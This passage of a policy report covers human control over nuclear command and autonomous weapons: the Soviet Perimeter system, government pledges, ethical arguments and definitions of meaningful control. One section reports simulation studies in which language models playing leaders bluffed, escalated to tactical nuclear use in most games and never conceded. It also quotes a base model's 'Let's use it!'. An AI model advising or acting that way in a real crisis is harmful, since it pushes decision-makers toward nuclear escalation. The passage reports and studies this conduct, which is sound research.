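The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American strike destroyed Moscow. If the country's leaders were killed, most of the decision to launch would no longer rest with them. The system went into service in 1985, and former Soviet officers have described roughly how it worked.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
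2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and tremors.
3. The system checks whether communications with the high command still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio firing orders to the missiles that are left.

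Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, said that the military considered and rejected a version of Perimeter with no people in it, though Western writers have often called the system fully automatic. Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter still exists, but they haven't published enough to show how it works today.

So a person decides at both the start and the end, but the second decision may be a weak safeguard. The duty officers would be underground, cut off from everyone who could correct a mistake, with instruments indicating that their country had been destroyed. They could refuse to launch, but they would be under strong pressure to do it.

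Perimeter did have one advantage for safety. Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate have to decide while the warning is still unconfirmed. Automating the last stage could give them more time, because they could wait to see whether the missiles were real, knowing that retaliation would happen anyway. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, touches on the same logic in discussing why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

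According to research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation leaves people less room to back down. *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes that finding as troubling for crisis stability. If the finding is right, a government might give up human control on purpose, as some players did in RAND's wargame.

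Perimeter also shows how loosely a promise of human control can be interpreted. A government that switched it on could truthfully say that a person had decided to use nuclear weapons, even if that person died before the first missile was launched. Turkey's interpretation of human control over conventional weapons would allow the same kind of claim.

### Warning and advice

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons has little direct knowledge of what is happening. Satellites and radars collect signals, computers turn them into tracks, and officers judge whether the tracks are an attack. The president then chooses from plans that other staff have already written, and crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. AI could be used at almost any of these stages while the president formally still makes the decision.

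Some of this is already happening or close to happening. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) reports that General Anthony Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command, spoke of using AI to automate data collection, streamline processing and share data faster with allies. It also warns that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems "regardless of whether humans remain in the decision-making loop".

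The 1979 alarm shows how that could happen. It ended because officers could compare one system with others that worked separately. Suppose a future system merges satellites, radar and intelligence into a single estimate, such as a 94% probability of attack. The estimate might be much more accurate than any one sensor. But if a false signal got into it, officers could check it against the original sources only if someone had kept them separate. A person under pressure may also accept a machine's recommendation without questioning it. Planning raises a similar problem, since a list that gives a president three ways to strike and no option to wait narrows the choice.

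AI could also make early-warning systems safer. A model that recognised sunlight on clouds, or matched an apparent attack to last month's exercise, could stop a false alarm in seconds and leave people more time. It is hard to test whether a model would do this in the rare case that matters, because nobody has training data from a real nuclear attack.

War on the Rocks proposes borrowing a method from civil nuclear power. Governments would set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, then show that each combination of AI and other parts stays below it. An advantage of this method is that it covers the whole system, including the people. But that probability would be very hard to estimate. Engineers can add up the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody knows how often a frightened head of state would make a mistake, and a few crises that ended peacefully provide little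 evidence.

An AI system could also start a crisis by attacking a country's nuclear command systems from outside. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that in both the United States and China, only people should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems, because the country attacked might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or was a malfunction. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously and from deciding to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared in September 2026.

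### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave when they make the decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. The models tended to escalate, and in a few runs some of them used nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* quotes the reason GPT-4-Base generated: "We have it! Let's use it!" OpenAI had not yet trained that model with human feedback to behave as an assistant, so its output is weak evidence about the models people use.

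Payne's 2026 study used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from concessions to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes carried out a more severe action than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents.

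Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models bluffed, tracked each other's reputations and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. In 95% of the games, at least one of them used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for military targets in the fighting and not for the enemy's cities. All-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw. (The Russian outlet Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* gives 95% as the share of simulated crises with "nuclear blackmail or escalation", which is a much looser claim.)

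The 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The study included only 21 games, and the result may depend on how Payne worded the scenarios and which options he offered. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the exercise as a strategy game, which it was. They also played only against one another, so the study can't show that people in the same position would have been more careful. Developers replace models within months, so a finding about these three may not hold for their successors.

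No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch, so the results are more relevant to the advice models might give. A staff officer in a hurry could ask a model for options and get a fluent argument for a limited nuclear strike, with no mention of backing down. A person would still make the decision, but might not hear the case for waiting, as Arkhipov's captain did. In these games, no model ever conceded.

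### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments on human control of nuclear weapons, and they cover different parts of the process.

| Commitment | What people must control | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Political statement |
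| Presidents Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | The human actions needed to carry out a president's decision; AI should also not compromise how weapons function or how crews verify orders | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | Non-binding resolution |

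The 2022 statement is much broader than the Biden-Xi understanding because the word "informing" extends it to warning and analysis. The statement leaves each government to decide which actions are "critical". Section 1638 protects the process of carrying out the president's decision but does little about how the president reaches it. It is also a statement of what AI "should not" do, with no penalty for violations.

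The Biden-Xi wording would not have covered the failures of 1979 or 1983. If Carter had ordered retaliation because of the alarm at NORAD, a person would have decided to use nuclear weapons, which would have met the condition the two presidents later agreed on. The understanding is still worth having because it rules out the simplest kind of automatic launch, and because China had not made such a statement before, even after the US State Department publicly asked it and Russia to do so in May 2024.

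The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution in the table, goes furthest. It warns of distorted decisions and shorter response times, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies under which their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It attributes the "informing and executing" pledge only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had joined it in 2022.

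The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. So none of the states that could act on the resolution voted for it, though three of them had already promised much of what it calls for.

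### What changed in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The conference therefore produced no agreed commitment on AI in nuclear command.

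The United States and China made more progress with each other. When Xi visited the White House in September, the two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its summary of the meeting, China said that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It argues that their value lies in reducing misunderstanding, as similar arrangements sometimes did in the Cold War.

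An incident channel could help in the situation Sisson worries about. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese command network by mistake, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack, provided Beijing believed the warning. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also said he expected the two to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

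Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that their governments were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear use. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI.

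The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is wider than the 2024 understanding because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it may be weaker, since a person can be "involved" without controlling anything. In the same interview Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would be very different rules.

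None of it appears in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

India, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, told a UN committee on 19 October that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported. India also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". At a December meeting, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control over existing ones and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Telugu-language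 report in ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

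## Why should a person decide on each use of lethal force?

Governments want people to control nuclear weapons because one mistake could kill millions. Most arguments for human control of other weapons would apply even if no mistake ever killed more than one person. They concern who is responsible for a wrongful death, what judgements an attacker must legally make, what people owe their enemies, and whether soldiers sometimes refuse to kill. Critics mostly reply that a machine might do better. The arguments also differ in how much control they support, and several support much less than having a person approve each target.

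### The judgements the law asks for

Proportionality is the hardest to automate of the three basic duties in the law of war. An attacker has to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Destroying a bridge might justify a serious risk to nearby houses on the day an enemy army is due to cross it, and almost no risk a week later. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but someone has to decide how much harm destroying the bridge would justify at that time. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that the law therefore implicitly requires human judgement.

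No treaty explicitly requires a person to decide on each use of lethal force. The diplomats who wrote the rules assumed that people would apply them, but that assumption is not a requirement. If a machine spared protected people more reliably than soldiers do, it would be odd to call it unlawful only because it was a machine.

That objection works better for distinction than for proportionality. Engineers can test whether software tells tanks from buses, because there is a right answer. Reasonable commanders disagree about the military value of a bridge, so a test could only measure how often the software agrees with the commanders its developers chose to consult. A person still has to judge proportionality, or at least set the terms of that judgement for a particular situation.

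This doesn't necessarily mean that a person must decide separately on each target. The law applies to attacks, and when the United Kingdom and several other states joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that they would assess military advantage from an attack as a whole. Nobody approves the landing point of each shell in a barrage. But the protocol prohibits bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. A lawyer could argue that this rule doesn't apply to a swarm that hits only tanks, because it wouldn't flatten the streets between them. The reason for the rule would still apply, though, because one tank may be parked in an empty yard and the next beside a school.

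The negotiators in Geneva have also been thinking in terms of attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, lists the restrictions in the draft the group was then considering. They include limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and the last of these would be pointless if a person had to approve each engagement.

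The legal case for checking each target is much stronger when the targets are people. A tank is still a military object when the missile arrives, but a soldier may have surrendered or collapsed from a wound since the launch, and the law protects him as soon as he does. Human Rights Watch wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and cites biased algorithms and the loss of human dignity among its reasons.

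### Who answers for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave it confusing orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

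1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent, because a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not to blame, because the orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
4. The machine is not to blame, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer in a way that would count as punishment.
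5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument is about future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be blamed for what they do. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray, so his argument gives little reason to object to Phalanx.

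The comparison with child soldiers may count against him. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, an adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent. If a commander can't predict what a weapon will do, that seems a reason to blame the commander more for launching it.

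*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a different objection to the argument, that it is incoherent to suppose a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Children are a difficult case for this objection, since they make decisions but we don't hold them fully responsible.

Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility. Suppose engineers build a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because they skimped on the concrete, they are to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would set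 that level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumes. If the level allowed the weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred fighters, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame, although someone might still owe their families compensation.

War already involves deaths that are no one's fault, so this gap isn't enough to condemn the weapons. But the officials who decide how strong the bridge must be answer to the people who will drive across it. A government that sets the tolerance level for a weapon decides how many mistakes are acceptable among another country's civilians, who can't vote it out.

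### What people owe their enemies

In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) raised concerns about whether they could comply with the law. He also objected that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life (quoted in JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). Better engineering would not remove this objection. A machine doesn't know what it is to die, so if it selects the victim, perhaps nobody has taken that life seriously.

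Asaro turns a similar idea into a duty. He argues that the rights to life and due process forbid letting a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. Sparrow thinks that if nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". In *Robots and respect* (2016), he later based his objection more directly on the respect that fighters owe one another.

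An obvious objection is that the victim is just as dead if a person aimed the missile, and probably never knew who fired it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a similarly titled paper by Sparrow, calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Bomber crews in the Second World War also didn't consider each person below them individually.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that dignity doesn't depend on what the victim feels or knows. A man sentenced to death without any judge reading his file would have a complaint even if the verdict were correct. But soldiers don't get a hearing from a human enemy either. The law lets their opponents kill them for belonging to the other side, whatever they have done. The comparison with a court is therefore more persuasive for police work, or for a civilian misidentified by a weapon as a fighter,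 than for a battle between armies.

Simpson and Müller expect the feeling that autonomous weapons are disrespectful to fade. They compare these weapons to artillery, which almost nobody now considers an insult to the enemy, and to supermarket self-checkouts, which shoppers disliked at first. They say convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. People may well get used to autonomous weapons, but they have also got used to practices that later generations found degrading.

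Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed the debate in 2019. She concluded that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several senses but that other weapons do too, and she advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. She seems right, because although there is something disturbing about killing people by category, it is hard to explain in terms of dignity why this is worse than shelling a map square.

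### Mercy, fear and revenge

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, and had the group flown to safety. Supporters of human control hope for people like Thompson, because a person can refuse a criminal order. But people also carried out the killings at My Lai, so requiring a human decision does not guarantee that civilians will be spared.

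Refusal can be rare even when people risk little by refusing. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men to shoot the Jews of the town of Józefów, but said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men took the offer at once, and perhaps 10% to 20% avoided the shooting in the end. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

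A few refusals also do little to stop a ruler who can find replacements. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers. Still, rulers have to worry that many soldiers will refuse at once, and large numbers of autonomous weapons would remove that worry.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Machines don't panic or want revenge. More importantly, they don't have to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint has perhaps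 two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family. A robot could wait to find out, because it would risk only a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment.

Arkin designed software he calls an "ethical governor" to keep such a machine within the law. Before the machine fires, the governor checks the proposed strike against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It then checks that the orders call for the strike, and searches for the weapon and the moment that would do the least harm to civilians. If any check fails, the machine does not fire.

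The governor can only apply its rules to the sensor data it receives. If the recognition software labels a shovel as a rifle, the governor may apply its rules correctly and still approve an unlawful killing. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long disputed that machines will be able to distinguish combatants from civilians well enough, and Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until they can.

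The two sides are partly talking about different governments. Arkin has in mind one that wants to obey the law and employs frightened, angry young people to fight for it, while the restraint argument is about one that doesn't want to obey. Such a government could delete the prohibitions from the governor, and every copy would then carry out the massacre without hesitating.

### How much risk may an attacker impose?

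Arkin's case depends on saving lives overall, and many philosophers think that isn't enough to justify putting someone in danger. Simpson and Müller try to answer this objection, starting with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. In the example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 of them will die on average. A government can choose one of four policies.

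| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before so that others will be safer, and those million could reasonably object. Nobody could make that complaint about G, which reduces everyone's risk, though by unequal amounts. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

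Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G. The attacker's soldiers stay at home and face no risk, while enemy civilians still face some, as they did when human soldiers fought. The weapons may be permissible if they expose those civilians to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller think this is most likely in the air, under water, in space and on nearly empty land. They summarise their position as "Regulate; don't ban". They add that meeting both conditions would not be enough to show that the weapons are permissible, because they might still make governments too ready to go to war.

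The argument is good, but a lower average risk to civilians isn't enough to support it. One of their examples is a weapon that targets the pickup trucks on which Islamic State mounted heavy machine guns. Suppose it made civilians in general safer but sometimes mistook a farmer's pickup full of pipes for a gun truck. Farmers might be in more danger than before, and the policy would look like F. Testers would have to measure the risk to such groups separately, which is hard before a war and harder during one.

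Their second condition also allows more human control than their slogan suggests. Besides an all-human army, the alternatives to an autonomous weapon include the same weapon made to wait for a person's approval. If that approval prevented more wrongful deaths than it caused, *r*₂ would not be as low as possible without it. The argument therefore requires human approval wherever approval reduces errors. How often it does so is an empirical question about operators and their working conditions.

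### The public conscience

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Its modern version, in Additional Protocol I, keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. These opponents argue that if the public finds it abhorrent for machines to decide whom to kill, such killing may already be unlawful.

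Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause creates obligations or only reminds states that older rules still apply. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. But that opinion was about nuclear weapons, and the court didn't conclude that the clause, or any other rule, prohibited them in all circumstances. The clause alone is therefore unlikely to outlaw armed drones.

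It is also unclear how to find out what the public conscience dictates, though a survey is one place to start. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran between January and March 2026, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the system took over progressively more of the decision. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows the average ratings for that statement and for two of the lethal uses.

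| Country | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
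| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People agreed strongly with the principle but, on average, mildly approved of a system that seems to break it. They may have pictured something like Phalanx, because the question described a defence system and "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues expect more opposition to an offensive weapon.

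How people felt about AI in general predicted their answers much better than their moral views did. The standardised association with support for the autonomous system was 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits and −0.17 for principled opposition to such weapons. The averages may also overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no answer. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of drone warfare.

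These results show unease about taking people out of lethal decisions, and governments could reasonably give that unease some weight. But the results don't show that the public conscience forbids taking people out. Nobody asked the respondents whether a person should approve each target or only the attack as a whole.

### Each target, or only the attack?

Asaro's duty comes closest to requiring a person to approve each use of force, because it applies in every case. But if respect means that someone must consider each victim, then artillery and most of modern warfare violate the duty, as autonomous weapons do. If someone only has to decide to attack these enemies, in this place, for this reason, then a commander who sends drones against one armoured column can show as much respect as a gunner does.

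Responsibility doesn't require approval of each target either. An officer who understands a weapon and launches it within narrow limits can answer for the results. Sparrow himself says that having a person approve every lethal decision would avoid his problem for a while, but he doubts it would solve the problem completely. He describes a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friends or enemies. If the software wrongly marks an aircraft as an enemy and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves.

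The best reason to require a person to approve each use of lethal force is that a massacre with drones would then need many willing operators instead of one willing officer. This restraint may be weak, though. At Józefów in 1942, most men in a German police battalion took part in a massacre of Jews even though their commander had let them opt out.

Under both the law and the acceptable-risk argument, the answer depends on the target. If a missile is flying towards a ship, both allow a sailor to switch on the gun and supervise it, because a missile can't surrender and the crew could die while waiting for approval. When the target is a man carrying a rifle down a street, the law requires someone or something to notice if he drops it and raises his hands. Until machines can do that reliably, both favour having a person look before the weapon fires.

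## What must the person know, decide and be able to stop?

A person who looks at a man in the street before the weapon fires has control only if they can learn something by looking and act on it in time. A military can't train or test anyone against the word "meaningful", so researchers have tried to break control down into things an observer could check. They agree that the person needs information, a real decision to make and some way to limit the damage. Their main disagreement is over whether that person must judge every target or may instead restrict the weapon so tightly beforehand that it makes few mistakes.

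### Four definitions

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered an early definition in a 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They began with how armed forces already use weapons, because a definition that most existing weapons failed to meet would show little about what autonomy changes. Their definition has three parts, none of which requires a person to approve each target. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its users, well enough for those users to control it effectively.

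Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who doubts that machines can reliably tell combatants from civilians, ranks arrangements by how much the person does.

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
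5. Software picks a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey accepts level 1 if the person is fully aware of what is happening in the target area, has time to think, and can call off the attack quickly. He accepts level 2 only if the person deliberates in the same way when choosing from the list. He rejects level 3 because people tend to approve what a machine suggests, and level 4 because doing nothing then counts as consent. His standard is therefore stricter than requiring a person to approve each attack, which level 3 would satisfy.

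In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control of a machine. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises as holding that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, so an ambulance pulling up beside a tank should change what the weapon does. Under "tracing", the system's actions must lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account.

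A weapon could meet both conditions with nobody near the controls. A remotely piloted drone could fail the first, tracking, if the video is too poor for its pilot to see the ambulance. Tracking is hard to test because nobody can stage every situation that might give a reason to hold fire. It also requires a response to moral reasons, so a swarm that carried out a massacre exactly as ordered would fail the condition even though it responded perfectly to its commander's reasons.

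The most practical of the four accounts is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC published in 2020. It sorts the available measures by what they act on. Some restrict the weapon, for example to certain targets, areas or lengths of time. Others control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. The rest concern how people and machines interact, including training, supervision and a way to intervene.

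The commander's two options, sending drones against armour on one stretch of road for twenty minutes or across a whole district overnight, show how far the definitions differ. The verdicts below are this report's applications of the definitions, whose sources do not discuss this case.

| Definition | One road, twenty minutes | Whole district, overnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass if the commander knows the road and the weapon | Probably fails, because nobody knows enough about the district for the whole night |
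| Sharkey | Fails, at level 4 or 5 | Fails, at level 4 or 5 |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether the drones would hold fire for good reasons, and on whether the commander understands them | The same test, with many more situations in which the drones could fail it |
| SIPRI and the ICRC | Can pass with suitable limits | Needs much tighter limits |

Only Sharkey's definition rules out the attack on the road. The others would let a commander rely on knowledge of the place and on limits to the weapon instead of judging each vehicle. How well that works depends on the limits, and none of the definitions gives numbers for them.

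### Control over effects

The ICRC has a legal argument for allowing this substitution. In 2026 it told the group of experts that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. The ICRC doesn't regard this as a new rule, because users are already expected under existing law to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

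An artillery crew can't steer a shell in flight, but it controls the shell's effects because it knows roughly where the shell will land, how far the fragments will travel and who is likely to be there. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows less about where it will strike, so they need to restrict the weapon more.

At the same session, Singapore objected to wording that would require people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. It argued that this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel made a similar point and said people can exercise judgement when designing a system, setting its operating limits, planning its mission and activating it.

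These objections don't really apply to the ICRC's position. A ship's crew can control the effects of a Phalanx gun by restricting it to fast incoming objects close to the ship and by switching it off when friendly aircraft approach. The harder dispute is over whether such restrictions are compulsory. Canada said it did not see the draft's measures as cumulative obligations, and that they should depend on context. The ICRC considers all of them required and already a bare minimum. The draft set no maximum area or duration, and parts of it required only that a user be able to limit the weapon, not that the user actually do so. If even these measures became optional, a commander could launch the overnight search and claim to have used good judgement.

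The ICRC also wanted the draft to restrict targets to things that are military by nature. That would exclude a farmhouse, which becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave. A weapon launched an hour earlier might not detect the change.

Control over effects is vulnerable because it depends on a forecast, and circumstances can change after launch, as when a school bus turns onto the road. The law requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected, but a commander who isn't watching won't see the change. Either someone must keep watching, with a working means of stopping the weapon, or the attack must be so short that little has time to change. A time limit is therefore a partial substitute for a stop button, and often a more dependable one, because it doesn't need a radio link.

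*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists elements that existing definitions tend to share. They include training, clear information, the means and time to intervene, testing for predictability, and an accountability framework covering the weapon's whole life. Together with the ICRC's limits, these elements suggest checks that a military could run on its own crews and weapons.

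| The person must | A way to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Know what else the weapon might mistake for a target | Ask crews to name likely mistakes, then compare their answers with the results of trials |
| Know who and what is in the area | Check how old the latest surveillance is, and how quickly traffic there changes |
| Decide why this attack is worth the expected harm | Look for reasons recorded before launch that are specific to this attack |
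| Decide the type of target, area, duration and number of strikes | In trials, put tempting targets just outside each limit |
| Be able to stop the weapon in time | Measure how long crews take to notice a problem and act, and compare it with the time available |
| Know what the weapon does if it loses contact | Cut the link during a trial |

Suppose a crew needs fifteen seconds to recognise a mistake but has only four in which to stop the weapon. The stop button then adds almost no protection, and the crew has to rely on the limits set before launch.

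### What a smaller search area achieves

A simple calculation shows how much limits can reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose a drone is searching for tanks in an area that also contains tractors, lorries and wrecks that its sensors could mistake for tanks. There are 0.5 of these look-alikes per square kilometre, and the drone attacks 2% of them. These numbers are invented.

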